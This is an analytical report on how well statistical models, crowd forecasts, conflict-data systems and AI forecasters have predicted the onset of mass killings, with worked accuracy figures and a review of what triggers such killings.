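Fifteen countries drawn at random from 142 would account for about 11% of events, so the list did three to five times better than chance. The UN row slightly understates the result because it leaves out Burundi, which was ninth on the list and received a UN warning in 2015. Including Burundi raises the score to five of 13, or 38%. However, a UN warning isn't a mass killing. The advisers also issued warnings about Egypt and Israel in these years, and a model that predicts their warnings is partly predicting what UN officials will worry about.

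The 0.96 is the most impressive figure in the table but the least informative, because it rests on two onsets. The task force recorded one in the Central African Republic in 2013 and one in Iraq in 2014, and Iraq was not on the list. Two onsets and 140 other countries make 280 pairs, and an AUC of 0.9643 means that the model ranked the country with the onset higher in 270 of them. The published list cannot have scored that well. With Iraq outside the top 15, at least 14 countries without an onset ranked above it, so the list could have ordered at most 266 pairs correctly, for an AUC of 0.95. The 0.96 comes from a later run of the model. According to a footnote, the project had not saved its original risk scores, and Goldsmith and Butcher got somewhat different results when they ran the old code again with updated software. Iraq must have ranked 12th or higher in that run.

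A gap of 0.01 hardly matters. But if Iraq had ranked 50th, the AUC would have been about 0.83, even with the same 15 countries on the list and the same single success. The results depend as much on the task force's coding. It recorded no onset in Syria, where the Early Warning Project dates a state-led mass killing from 2011. If the task force had recorded that onset, the list would have identified two of three onsets.

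The model used no data from after 2010, so the forecast was out of sample for the whole period. But the uprisings in Libya and Syria were over a year old when the list came out, and the team knew about them while it was finishing its work. Only the later events test what the team could foresee, and among these the Central African Republic was a success. The International Crisis Group, which employs analysts to watch for such risks, began to signal serious concern only after the coup of 2013. According to Pacific Standard's *This Political Scientist Forecasted the Central African Republic Genocide*, no other forecast had ranked the country so high, and one prominent model had left it off its list.

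### Harff and Gurr's lists

Harff and Gurr published lists of at-risk countries for 2011, 2013 and 2015. Each list named 17 to 20 countries and was meant to cover a single year. Goldsmith and Butcher compared these lists with the 15 countries named by the Atrocity Forecasting Project. They tested the lists against UN warnings because those gave the most cases.

| | Harff and Gurr | Atrocity Forecasting Project |
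|---|---|---|
| **Three separate years** | | |
| Countries flagged | 57 | 45 |
| Flagged countries with a UN warning | 7 | 8 |
| Precision | 12% | 18% |
| True-positive rate | 50% | 57% |
| **2011–15 as one period** | | |
| Countries flagged | 20 | 15 |
| Flagged countries with a UN warning | 4 | 5 |
| Precision | 20% | 33% |
| True-positive rate | 31% | 38% |

Two of these figures differ from those in Goldsmith and Butcher's article, which gives Harff and Gurr 40 false alarms over the three years and a precision of 14.9%. The article's yearly counts add up to 50 false alarms, which lowers the precision to 12%. The article also calls the 20% and 33% true-positive rates, but both are shares of the countries flagged.

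The comparison has no clear winner. The differences between the rankings are not statistically significant, and the people who ran the comparison had produced one of them. The Atrocity Forecasting Project did get the same results from a shorter list of countries, which matters to a government deciding where to send its diplomats.

Harff and Gurr later used a different statistical method to forecast the same thing, and only eight of the 20 countries on their new list for 2011 had been on the old one. On those 20 countries, their new ranking did slightly better than the Atrocity Forecasting Project's at predicting UN warnings (an AUC of 0.73 against 0.68) and much worse at predicting the task force's two onsets (0.53 against 0.94). On Genocide Watch's cases, both teams scored below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. Goldsmith and Butcher were reluctant to draw strong conclusions from so few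 cases.

### The list for 2016–20

For its 2016 to 2020 forecast, the Atrocity Forecasting Project fitted the model to data from 1955 to 2014 and applied it to conditions in 2015. The new list, in order of risk, was South Sudan, Sudan, Iraq, Nigeria, Yemen, Syria, Afghanistan, Somalia, Russia, Libya, Mali, the Central African Republic, Pakistan, Egypt and Algeria. Goldsmith and Butcher wrote that if genocidal killing happened by 2020, the chances were high that it would be in one or more of these countries.

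Myanmar and Ethiopia are missing from the list. Myanmar had been sixth on the previous list, and the UN advisers had issued a warning about it in 2015, the year the model's input data came from. In 2017 its army carried out its main campaign of killing against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. In November 2020 the Ethiopian government sent its army into the northern region of Tigray, where its forces and their Eritrean allies killed Tigrayan civilians.

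The Early Warning Project records four mass killings that began between 2016 and 2020: those of the Rohingya in Myanmar, people accused of using or selling drugs in the Philippines, villagers attacked by Islamist militants in Burkina Faso, and Tigrayans in Ethiopia. None of the four countries was on the Atrocity Forecasting Project's list. Counting all four as misses would be unfair, because that list was meant to predict genocide and politicide, and the drug killings don't clearly qualify. The Rohingya and Tigrayan cases are harder to excuse, since state forces attacked an ethnic group in both.

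The list was much better at identifying places where killing was already happening. Nine of its 15 countries had a mass killing under way at the start of 2016, according to the Early Warning Project's dating. The conditions that mark a country as dangerous (civil war, guerrilla tactics, a recent history of atrocities) are often found where killing has already started.

### How the Early Warning Project builds its ranking

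The Early Warning Project has changed its method since it began. Jay Ulfelder, a political scientist who helped to lead it, described the original version in *A new project wants to forecast mass killings before they happen* (The Monkey Cage, 2015). That version averaged three models, two based on theories of mass killing and one produced by a machine-learning algorithm, and it forecast only killing by states. The present version is a single logistic regression that covers both states and nonstate groups. It gives each country one number, which doesn't separate the risk of killing by the government from the risk of killing by nonstate groups.

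The regression turns the 30 or so variables into a probability:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Here p is the chance of an onset within two years, each x is one of the variables, and each β is the weight that the computer gives it. With so few onsets since 1960 to learn from, an ordinary regression would give some variables large weights by accident. The project therefore uses elastic-net regularization, which adds a penalty for large weights to the quantity that the computer minimises:

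penalty = λ × [α Σ|βⱼ| + ½(1 − α) Σβⱼ²]

λ sets how heavy the penalty is, and α sets the mix of its two parts. The part with absolute values pushes the weights of weak predictors to zero, which drops those variables from the model. The part with squares shrinks the weights of overlapping variables together, so the model can divide weight between censorship and freedom of discussion, for example, instead of putting it all on one.

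The project then applies the fitted model to the latest data for every independent country with more than 500,000 people. The ranking for 2024 and 2025 used data from 2023, which most sources had published by the middle of 2024, but it came out on 17 December 2024, when nearly half of the two-year window had passed. Bangladesh's 13th place therefore did not reflect the mass protests of 2024, in which state forces killed hundreds of civilians. The project's website lets users adjust a country's data. Changing Bangladesh's data to show systematic political killings approved by its top leaders would raise its estimated risk from 4.9% to 8% and move it up to sixth.

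### Two onsets in three

In the project's out-of-sample tests, about two-thirds of the countries that went on to have a new mass killing ranked in the top 30, which the project calls high-risk.

At the historical rate of 1.4% a year, 168 countries would have about 2.4 onsets of mass killing a year. The 30 flagged countries would account for two-thirds of these, or about 1.6, so one or two of them would see a new mass killing in a typical year, a precision of about 5%. The other 138 countries would share the remaining 0.8 onsets, a risk of about 0.6% each. A flagged country would therefore be about nine times as likely to have an onset as an unflagged one. Thirty countries chosen at random would account for about 18% of onsets rather than 67%.

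Before the project existed, Ulfelder (2011) argued in a seminar paper, *Making a Case for (Imperfect) Statistical Modeling*, that statistical forecasts should beat expert judgment but would never be precise enough to target preventive action when resources are limited. He thought them worth making anyway. Whether 5% precision is good enough depends on what a government does with the list. It is far too low to justify sending troops, but adequate for choosing which 30 countries deserve a closer look.

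The figure of 1.6 hits a year may be too high for the present, because the model's average estimate for 2024–25 (1.6% over two years) is below the historical rate. Across 168 countries, that average implies 2.7 onsets in two years, compared with 4.7 at the historical rate. The project calls the two numbers similar, though the first is little more than half the second.

The number of recent mass killings is closer to the model's estimate than to the historical rate. The project's lists for the end of 2021 and the end of 2023 contain eight mass killings that began in the ten years from 2014 to 2023. The model's average implies about 13, and the historical rate about 23. The real total is probably above eight, since the project adds some onsets years late and neither list includes episodes that ended before 2021. Even so, a count of eight or fewer would occur by chance in about one decade in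 12 if the model were right, and almost never if the historical rate still applied. The 2019–20 edition's estimates were higher, averaging between 2% and 3% over two years, which implies three to five onsets. The project has so far recorded two for those years, in Burkina Faso and Tigray. The current average is below the long-run rate, but nothing in the past decade suggests that it is too low.

With so few onsets, an effect of AI would also be hard to detect. Suppose AI doubled the rate from 0.8 onsets a year to 1.6, raising the expected number over five years from four to eight. Eight or more would be surprising at the old rate, with a probability of about one in 20, but even at the doubled rate the probability would be only a little over half. A real doubling could therefore easily go unnoticed until the 2030s.

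### The rankings it has published

Ulfelder was encouraged by the Early Warning Project's first results. He told The Monkey Cage in September 2015 that the three countries with recent onsets of state-led mass killing (Egypt, Nigeria and South Sudan) had all been among the highest-risk cases beforehand, but that there had been too few events to grade the forecasts with much confidence. The project has since redated the Nigerian government's killing of suspected Boko Haram supporters to 2009, before its rankings existed. Ulfelder also said that 2014 had seen no clear onset of state-led killing, but the project's *State of the World* (2022) lists one against Sunnis in Iraq that began that year.

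Myanmar is the best-known success. It ranked first when the project launched publicly in 2015, according to Quartz's *Researchers have mapped countries with high risk of state-led mass atrocities*, and the project dates the start of the mass killing there to 2016. The project's 2017 ranking is weaker evidence of foresight. The Independent's *Global risk of genocide hits 10-year high* reported that Myanmar was third, after Sudan and Yemen, and the army's main assault on the Rohingya followed later that year. But the article already mentions reports of murder, rape and the destruction of Rohingya villages.

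The forecast for Ethiopia was right, though by a narrow margin. The Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for Mass Killings 2019–20* (2019) came out a year before the war in Tigray and ranked Ethiopia tenth. The two previous editions had ranked it 12th and then 32nd, just outside the high-risk group. Most of the rise from 32nd to tenth came from a decline in one variable, men's freedom of movement, as scored by V-Dem, a research institute that rates countries' political institutions. The current model's 30 variables do not include it.

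Two later mass killings also began in countries ranked in the top 30. Myanmar ranked 17th in the edition before the project recorded its third mass killing there, the junta's killing of its opponents from 2021, according to project text reproduced by Progressive Voice, a Myanmar rights group. Sudan had been in the top ten for years when the Rapid Support Forces began their own campaign in Darfur in 2023. These successes are weaker evidence of forecasting skill than they seem, because a country with a long record of atrocities ranks near the top almost every year. These few cases also leave out Burkina Faso and the Philippines, so they cannot replace the project's own figure of two in three.

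Positions further down are unstable. South Sudan went from 86th to 18th between the 2023–24 and 2024–25 editions although its data had barely changed. The Early Warning Project attributed the jump to small adjustments in the model. Turkey fell from eighth to 24th in 2019. Region also affects the rankings heavily. Venezuela ranked 81st and Haiti 96th for 2024–25, and the model lowered both estimates because the countries are in the Americas. The ranking is therefore least reliable for a country that turns to mass killing in a region with little record of it.

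### The 2025–26 ranking against events

The latest edition, for 2025–26, ranks Myanmar first, followed by Chad, Sudan, India, Burkina Faso and Pakistan, with Iran 15th and Syria 20th. It used data from 2024 but came out in mid-December 2025, so only the events of 2026 test it as a forecast. The project had not published a 2026–27 edition by early December 2026, but its last two editions came out in mid-December, so the next may appear soon.

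The record doesn't support counting Sudan as a clear success. The Rapid Support Forces took El Fasher in October 2025, and WEAA (2026), a US radio station, gave a UN figure of more than 60,000 people killed within days. The ranking appeared two months later. The previous edition came out before the massacres and put Sudan second, but they most likely count as part of the 2023 Darfur episode. Sudan's ranking was for the chance of a separate mass killing, such as one by the army against a new group, or one by the Rapid Support Forces against the Nuba in South Kordofan, where they had killed 70 people in February 2024.

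Syria's ranking has a similar timing problem. Assad fell in December 2024, and forces linked to the new government killed members of the Alawite minority on the coast in March 2025. Under the project's rules, a new government counts as a new perpetrator. When the Taliban took over Afghanistan, the project ended the old nonstate episode and said that mass killing by the Taliban in power would count as a new, state-led one. The Alawite killings could therefore count as an onset if the number of civilian victims passes 1,000, but Syria's 20th-place ranking came nine months after them, so it could not have predicted them.

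Iran is the most useful test. The project's list of mass killings under way at the end of 2023 did not include one in Iran. In January 2026, a few weeks after the ranking came out, Iranian security forces fired on protesters across the country. The project can count demonstrators as a targeted group. It recorded a mass killing in Myanmar after the UN reported more than 1,500 people killed in the first year after the 2021 coup. If it finds that the Iranian state killed at least 1,000 people as suspected opponents, this will be a new state-led onset in a country that the model had flagged but given low odds. Iran's estimate must have been below the 7.5% given to India, which ranked fourth.

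The project has not yet decided whether any of these cases count as onsets, because its latest published list stops at the end of 2023. If it takes as long to decide them as it did with Burkina Faso, the score for 2026 will not be final until the 2030s.

### Prevention, and the cost of keeping score

A ranking's measured accuracy can fall when its warnings help prevent killing. Suppose three countries are heading for mass killing and a ranking has flagged two of them. If no one intervenes, its true-positive rate is 67%. If diplomats stop the killing in one of the flagged countries, only two onsets happen, one of them flagged, and the rate falls to 50%, even though the forecast was the same. Harff attributed her model's false alarm over Indonesia to this kind of prevention.

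Prevention cannot explain most false alarms, though. The Early Warning Project's top 30 contains about 28 a year. Even if prevention stopped as many mass killings in those countries as went ahead, it would account for fewer than two of them. The project's staff don't claim that prevention is that common. The Wire reported that Lawrence Woocher, research director of the museum centre that runs the project, wrote in the foreword to the 2025–26 edition that warnings about Myanmar, South Sudan and Ethiopia had not led to enough early action. The model was also trained on data from decades in which outsiders sometimes intervened, so its estimates already allow for the usual amount of prevention. Prevention would make it overstate the risk only if it were more common than usual.

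Political turmoil moved Burundi from 56th place in 2015 to sixth in 2016, with an estimated risk of just over 4%. During that period, the UN documented torture and "genocidal rhetoric" by the government. The project's later lists of continuing mass killings do not include Burundi. International pressure may have helped, but if the 4% estimate was correct, a country at that level of risk would avoid mass killing about 96% of the time, so this one outcome is weak evidence about the forecast's accuracy.

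Funding cuts threaten the data more than the method. The Early Warning Project maintains only one dataset, the list of mass killings. Its other inputs come from organisations such as the UN, the World Bank, V-Dem and the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which have to produce figures for nearly every country every year. In 2025 the US government closed its aid agency, USAID, and ended its funding for the Demographic and Health Surveys, household surveys that supply infant mortality figures for many poor countries. High infant mortality was one of the main reasons Chad came first in the 2024–25 ranking. The damage to the forecasts should be small at first, because infant mortality changes slowly and old figures stay roughly right for a few years. Losing the yearly counts of battle deaths or the ratings of political killings would be much worse, because these can change quickly.

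Closing USAID also removed one of the ranking's intended users. The Global Fragility Act, a 2019 US law, gave the head of USAID a part in choosing priority countries for conflict prevention, and it names the Early Warning Project's assessment among the lists to consult. The project's *Statistical Risk Assessment 2024–25* quotes the provision.

Cuts did not cause all the gaps in the record. The Atrocity Forecasting Project kept its top 15 for 2011–15 but not the underlying scores, and Harff and Gurr could not supply the full rankings behind their public lists. The Political Instability Task Force's record of genocides did not extend past 2014 until mid-2017, so Goldsmith and Butcher looked for other ways to score the forecasts.

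## Forecasts by crowds, conflict-data systems and AI models

The Early Warning Project ranks countries once a year, so its ranking doesn't reflect a coup or a new war until the next edition. Volunteers on a forecasting website, models that use monthly death counts, and AI systems that read the news can all update their estimates within days or weeks. There is less evidence of how well these methods forecast mass killing than there is for the country rankings, and some of them forecast a different kind of event.

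### The public opinion pool

In April 2017 the Early Warning Project began asking the public questions about mass killing on Good Judgment Open, a website run by a company that the psychologist Philip Tetlock co-founded. Tetlock's research had found that volunteers with no special expertise often forecast better than trained intelligence analysts. By that September, 317 people had made 7,025 forecasts, according to the project's *Opinion Pool Update*.

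Each question named a country and asked how likely it was that an armed group there would systematically kill at least 1,000 civilians within a given 12 months. Participants had to give a numerical probability. The Early Warning Project defended this requirement by citing a four-year geopolitical forecasting experiment, which suggested that such probabilities add useful information even for rare events.

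Killing already under way could count, so these were not forecasts of onsets. The project opened a new set of questions every three months, and its staff later judged the outcome in each of 17 countries.

| Period | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| April 2017 to March 2018 | Iraq, Myanmar, Philippines, South Sudan | 13 countries |
| July 2017 to June 2018 | Myanmar, Philippines, South Sudan (first judged no) | 14 countries |
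| October 2017 to September 2018 | South Sudan | 16 countries |

Eight of the 51 questions, or 16%, resolved as yes, compared with the 1.4% of countries that have a new mass killing in a typical year. Because the periods overlap, those eight came from only four countries. Iraq appears once because the jihadist group ISIS killed more than 2,000 civilians in Mosul after the first period began, as Zapata explained in *Early Warning Project Question Resolutions*.

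The crowd's forecasts for Myanmar rose as a mass killing unfolded. The army's main attacks on the Rohingya began on 25 August 2017. The crowd put the risk at 8% on 31 August and at 55% on 18 September. Zapata's *GJO Closing July 1 2017-June 30 2018* cites refugee surveys by Médecins Sans Frontières, which estimated at least 6,700 violent deaths between 25 August and 24 September. Much of the killing had therefore probably happened before the crowd put the risk above 50%. The crowd updated far faster than a yearly ranking could, but it was responding to burned villages and fleeing refugees.

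The questions for October 2017 to September 2018 closed to new forecasts on 31 December, nine months before the period ended. The final crowd forecast was 3% for Mali, from 64 people (Good Judgment Open 2017), and 2% for Iraq, from 52 (Good Judgment Open). Older questions on the site had drawn about 200 people each. Both questions resolved as no, but a 2% forecast for every country would have done as well on these two. The crowd's score for the whole set depends almost entirely on South Sudan, the only yes. If the crowd gave every other country 2%, its Brier score was 0.010 with a 60% forecast for South Sudan and 0.053, about five times worse, with a 5% forecast.

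The staff nearly got South Sudan's outcome wrong. ACLED, a database of violent incidents that relies heavily on news reports, counted 497 civilian deaths there in the period. Then a study estimated that the war had caused nearly 400,000 deaths since 2013, including 23,922 during the period. Samuels concluded in *Early Warning Project Question Resolutions* that even a fraction of those deaths would pass the threshold, and reversed the earlier "no" for the July set. Until the study appeared, a forecaster who had correctly judged that the killing was continuing would have looked wrong.

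Other outcomes depended on which 12 months were counted or on whether the perpetrators were treated as one armed group. In the Philippines, ACLED attributed 1,032 deaths to the government's anti-drug campaign between July 2017 and June 2018, enough for the question to resolve as yes. Moving the period three months later lowered the figure to about 850, and the question resolved as no even though the campaign was continuing. In Nigeria, ACLED attributed 1,653 civilian deaths to a "Fulani Ethnic Militia", but experts consulted by the project said these were many separate groups involved in local disputes, so that question also resolved as no. Forecasters therefore had to predict how the staff would count deaths as well as the violence itself.

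The project later paused the pool to analyse its data, according to the Early Warning Project's *About Crowd Forecasting*.

### Ranking countries by vote

The project's other crowd method ranks countries without estimating probabilities. Each December from 2013, a web page showed visitors two countries at a time and asked which was more likely to have a new mass killing in the coming year. Software turned the votes into a ranking. The survey for 2021 drew 4,062 votes in 54 sessions, so at most 54 people took part.

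That survey ranked Myanmar 17th, the same as the statistical model did, two months before the army seized power and began killing its opponents. The survey for 2019 did less well. It left Burkina Faso out of its top 30, but the project now dates an onset there to that year. The Early Warning Project's staff wrote in *Survey Results* that they did not know how accurate the method was.

Some voters may also have confused a new mass killing with the continuation of an old one, as the Early Warning Project's *Relative Risk of Mass Killing Onset in 2019* (2019) warned. Eight of the top ten countries for 2019 already had a mass killing under way. The project's staff mainly use the survey to choose countries for closer study, especially where the voters and the model disagree. For 2021, the voters ranked Sri Lanka eighth and Eritrea ninth, much higher than the model did.

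### VIEWS and its prediction competitions

VIEWS, the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System, is a research project of the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University. Every month it forecasts the number of deaths in fighting that involves a government, for each country and each month up to three years ahead. It also makes forecasts for squares of land about 55 km across in Africa and the Middle East. The models combine monthly death counts from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program with data that change more slowly, on population, the economy, political institutions and geography.

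A forecast of deaths in fighting can badly understate mass killing. PRIO (2025) reported that Sudan's projected death toll for 2026 had more than doubled in a month but was still below the roughly 7,200 deaths recorded there so far in 2025. The UN Human Rights Office documented more than 6,000 killings in the first three days of the assault on El Fasher alone, and some estimates of the toll there exceed 60,000. The Uppsala programme counts deaths only from individually reported incidents, and it counts deliberate attacks on civilians separately from battles.

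VIEWS has twice invited other researchers to compete. In the first competition, teams forecast how much the number of deaths in African countries would rise or fall between October 2020 and March 2021. In PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition*, the organisers reported that the models improved on a baseline, and that a combination of all the forecasts was significantly better than the average entry. The second result is weaker than it sounds, because when forecasts are scored by squared error, their average can never score worse than the forecasts do on average.

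Whether the entries beat a "no change" forecast depended on the scoring. The organisers designed a new score that penalised forecasters for getting the direction of change wrong as well as the size, and a model that always predicted no change beat every entry on that score. Most countries have little or no fighting in most months, so "no change" is usually right, and a forecaster who predicts an escalation that never comes scores worse. The score also rewarded forecasters for predicting smaller changes than they expected.

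In the second competition, described in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024), teams forecast a range of possible death tolls with probabilities attached. PRIO counted 13 teams and 23 models. The teams first made trial forecasts for 2018 to 2023, using only earlier data, and then forecast July 2024 to June 2025 before anyone knew the outcome.

One measure of such forecasts, the interval score, is the width of the range that should contain the outcome 90% of the time, plus 20 times the number of deaths by which the real toll fell outside that range. Lower scores are better. The table gives average scores per country and month in the trial years for one entry, a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models), and for three simple baselines.

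| Forecast | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 121 | 102 | 382 | 1,436 | 2,285 | 842 |
| Range of the country's past 12 months | 187 | 89 | 345 | 1,436 | 2,142 | 1,043 |
| Same as the last known month | 381 | 173 | 456 | 1,691 | 2,599 | 13,524 |
| No deaths anywhere | 483 | 460 | 641 | 1,747 | 2,419 | 1,071 |

The transformer outperformed a baseline that repeats the last known month every year, by between 12% and 94%. The 94% margin is mostly due to the baseline's poor forecast for 2023, which repeated the death tolls of October 2022, when the war in Ethiopia was extremely deadly. The two sides signed a truce in early November, so the baseline most likely kept predicting very high death tolls for another year. Against a better baseline, which assumes that the coming months will resemble the country's past twelve, the transformer was only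 about 1% better on average and did worse in 2019, 2020 and 2022.

The scores also show that new wars are much harder to forecast than continuing ones. In 2018 the transformer's score was about 75% better than that of a forecast of no deaths anywhere, and in 2019 it was 78% better. In 2022 it was only 6% better. The forecasts looked 3 to 14 months ahead, so the 2021 forecasts used data ending in October 2020, days before the war in Tigray began, and the 2022 forecasts used data ending four months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

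Forecasting deaths in an ongoing war is easier than forecasting the start of a new one, because each month's death toll is usually similar to the last. A country at peace records zero conflict deaths each month, as do many others that will stay at peace. Its other data may hardly change before fighting starts, because the decision to attack is made in private. PRIO's organisers thought that conflict forecasting probably has a ceiling on its accuracy for this sort of reason. Forecasting the onset of a mass killing is closer to forecasting a new war, although mass killings often start inside a war that VIEWS is already tracking.

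### AI models as forecasters

Much of what researchers call AI in conflict forecasting is still machine learning on tables of numbers. *Beyond Closed Doors (2025)*, for example, describes an open-source framework scored by AUC on data from VIEWS and the Uppsala programme. A language model instead takes a question and a set of news articles and writes its reasoning and a probability, much as a volunteer on Good Judgment Open would.

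On general questions, the best of these systems now forecast about as well as the best people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus, using questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. Their lead had been similarly small that spring, and 20 points a year earlier. Metaculus's points are logarithmic, so a lead of 20 means that the professionals typically gave about 22% more probability to what happened, while a lead of 0.26 means about 0.3% more.

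A tie of this kind reveals little about how well the bots would estimate the risk of a mass killing. Suppose the true risk is 2% in each of many countries, and a bot always says 1%. Its average loss to a forecaster who always says 2% is

100 × [0.02 × ln(0.02 / 0.01) + 0.98 × ln(0.98 / 0.99)] ≈ 0.39 points per question.

A bot could understate the risk of atrocities by half in every country and still have a score that trails by only about as much as the bots' scores did on Metaculus. That error would matter a good deal to a government deciding whether to act, but detecting it would take thousands of forecasting questions.

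Past events could supply thousands of test questions, but a language model may answer from memory if the events happened before its training data ends. A model trained in 2026 has almost certainly been trained on text about the 2017 violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar. If it gave Myanmar a 70% risk for that year, nobody could tell how much of the estimate was foresight. Telling the model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can check that it has.

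Researchers can test a model only on events after its training data ends, and give it only articles published before each event, but information about the outcome can still leak in. Someone may have edited an old web page since, and a search engine may favour articles that later events made famous. The choice of questions can also give the answer away, since people tend to write test questions about countries where something happened. Late corrections to atrocity data can reveal outcomes too. One list still omitted Burkina Faso's 2019 onset in 2022, and a model could have learned of the onset from a later version.

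Questions about future events, like those on Metaculus, avoid these leaks. But at the recent rate of about one new mass killing a year, a live test would take a decade to collect ten cases. A quicker test would use more common events that often precede mass killing, such as coups, massacres of 25 or more civilians, or a doubling of monthly deaths. Good results would be evidence that a model can assess a crisis, but not that it can estimate how often such crises end in mass killing. Historical base rates are still a better guide to that.

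AI models can now cover countries that human forecasters neglect. A question about Mali attracted 64 volunteers, and most countries attract none. A bot can reread the news on all 168 countries every day and flag those where its estimate has jumped, so that an analyst can look closer. But its estimates are only as good as the reporting, and governments that are killing civilians often keep reporters out. In South Sudan, a system that read only the news would have found just a few hundred of the deaths.

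### Whether faster warning would help prevention

The value of a few weeks' notice depends on how quickly the killing happens. In Myanmar, the worst of the killing took about a month. Even if the crowd had reached 55% on 25 August, foreign governments would have had little time to agree on sanctions or send peacekeepers, though they could have pressed the army and helped Bangladesh prepare for refugees. The campaigns in South Sudan and the Philippines lasted for years, so a warning could still have saved lives long after they began, but an accurate count of the dead would have been more useful there.

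Warnings can also go to the people in danger, who can act on shorter notice than a government can. Ceasefire's *First to Know* (2021), a report on South Sudan, treats who gives a warning and who receives it as a central issue. Villagers who learn that a militia is a day away can leave, but this requires a forecast for their district rather than the whole country.

Forecasting violence in individual towns is possible but, so far, not very precise. In *Predicting Local Violence*, Blair, Blattman and Hartman (2014) surveyed 242 towns and villages in Liberia, used conditions in 2008 to model violence in 2010, and then made forecasts for 2012 before collecting that year's data. The violence was mostly murder, rape and trial by ordeal, and 40 of the towns had at least one incident. The best model used only five of 56 risk factors and identified up to 88% of the violent towns, or about 35 of the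 40.

The model also raised about 4.5 false alarms for each success, or roughly 158 in total. It must therefore have flagged about 193 towns, 80% of those in the study, and a police force using this setting would have had to watch them all. Flagging 80% of the towns at random would have caught about 80% of the violent ones, compared with the model's 88%. Violence occurred in 18% of the flagged towns and 16.5% of all towns. The model's AUC of 0.65 means that its ranking held some information, and a stricter cutoff would have reduced false alarms but missed more violence.

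A daily forecast for every district would produce many more such false alarms. Villagers who flee several times from attacks that never come may stay put the next time, and a foreign ministry that receives hundreds of alerts a month will learn to ignore them. The yearly ranking had already provided warning for Myanmar, South Sudan and Ethiopia, but in Woocher's view too little early action followed. Faster forecasts would help most where someone has decided in advance what to do when the forecast risk rises, such as opening a border, sending monitors or moving people out.

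## Case histories: what sets off mass killing and who carries it out

A government that wants to act before a mass killing begins needs to know which events to watch for. The country rankings help little with this, because a country can stay near the top for decades. In *Triggers for Mass Killing*, a report to the Political Instability Task Force, Valentino (2016) looked instead at the months before each killing.

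### The events before 32 mass killings

Valentino reviewed all 32 cases since 1990 in which a state began a mass killing inside its own borders. He defined a trigger as an event that precedes the killing, changes the status quo, is not itself part of the killing, and directly prompts the decision to start. He identified ten kinds of possible trigger from earlier research and recorded which of them had happened in the first, second and fifth years before each onset.

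He recorded these events whether or not they had a connection to the killing. For example, he recorded an August 1994 protest against Boris Yeltsin in Moscow for the mass killing in Chechnya that December, though the two had no direct link. A forecaster cannot know at the time which protest will matter, so a fair test has to include the irrelevant ones. For comparison, he coded ten randomly chosen years from countries that the task force's model rated high-risk, excluding years just before or during a mass killing. Separately, he used histories and news reports to identify a primary trigger for each onset, the one event that best explained it.

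| Event | Primary trigger (cases) | Year before onset | Two years before | Five years before | High-risk comparison years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protests, strikes or riots by 10,000 or more people | 8 | 53% | 34% | 28% | 40% |
| Coup attempt or first major rebel attack | 8 | 50% | 25% | 6% | 10% |
| New national leader | 6 | 44% | 16% | 9% | 20% |
| Opposition movement forms or has a major political success | 4 | 53% | 41% | 19% | 10% |
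| Rebels escalate an existing conflict | 2 | 16% | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| Opposition loses military power | 1 | 9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Opposition gains military power | 0 | 16% | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| Ruler or ruling party loses a national election | 0 | 19% | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| International war begins | 0 | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Defeat or stalemate in an international war | 0 | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Protests set off a quarter of the killings, and coups and first rebel attacks together set off another quarter. In three cases, no primary trigger met his rules. In Zaire in 1993 and the Niger Delta in 1990, the protests that started the violence were too small to count. In Kosovo in 1998, rebels had been attacking the police for two years, and it is unclear why the Serbian government's response escalated so sharply that March.

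The zeros for elections and wars partly reflect Valentino's rule that the primary trigger is the most immediate cause. In Côte d'Ivoire, Laurent Gbagbo lost the November 2010 election and refused to leave office, but Valentino named the protests that followed as the trigger. Saddam Hussein's killing of Iraqi Shiites in 1991 came after his defeat in the Gulf War, but Valentino named the Shiite protests in Basra as the trigger.

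A trigger's value as a warning depends on how much more often it happens before a mass killing than at other times, so even a common trigger can be a poor warning. A country among the 30 that the Early Warning Project flags has a risk of roughly 5% a year. Large protests happened in 53% of the years before an onset and in 40% of the comparison years, so news of one would multiply the odds by 1.3 and raise that risk only to about 6.5%. A new leader would raise it to about 10%, and a coup attempt or first rebel attack to about 21%. The last figure is the least certain because it rests on a single event in ten comparison years. With two events, it would be about 12%.

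Chesler and Verdeja started with possible triggers and tested whether mass killings by states tended to follow them. They examined seven kinds of event in all countries between 1989 and 2017. Successful coups and serious battlefield losses by the government were the strongest and most consistent triggers, especially in unstable autocracies with little rule of law. Protests generally did not trigger mass killing, though violent ones had a weak effect in autocracies. This is compatible with Valentino's finding that protests preceded many of the killings he studied, since most protests are not followed by mass killing. His categories also did not directly record a government's defeat in battle by rebels.

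### Opportunity, preference and new weapons

Valentino borrowed a distinction from James Fearon and David Laitin's work on what triggers civil wars. An opportunity shock makes mass killing easier to carry out, for example when rebels lose a region and the army can reach the civilians who live there. A preference shock makes it more attractive to rulers, for example when a new leader arrives with a hostile ideology or an opposition movement starts to look dangerous. Of the 29 primary triggers he identified, 28 were preference shocks. The exception was Sri Lanka in 2009, where the Tamil Tiger rebels were losing the war.

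A sharp increase in the government's own military power could also be an opportunity shock. Valentino wrote that he "did not see evidence of this dynamic in the historical record", and left it off his list of ten. If no government since 1990 began a mass killing because it had become better armed, that is somewhat reassuring about new weapons, including those that use AI.

The reassurance is limited, because Valentino never counted such cases. Even if he had looked carefully and found none, the effect could still exist. If one onset in 20 began this way, a set of 32 would contain none about 19% of the time. His categories also focus on what other people do to a government, so they may not capture a government's own arms purchases. A primary trigger had to fall within the 12 months before the killing, but armies usually build up over years. A ruler who spent five years equipping his security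 forces and then ordered them to shoot demonstrators would appear in the data under protests.

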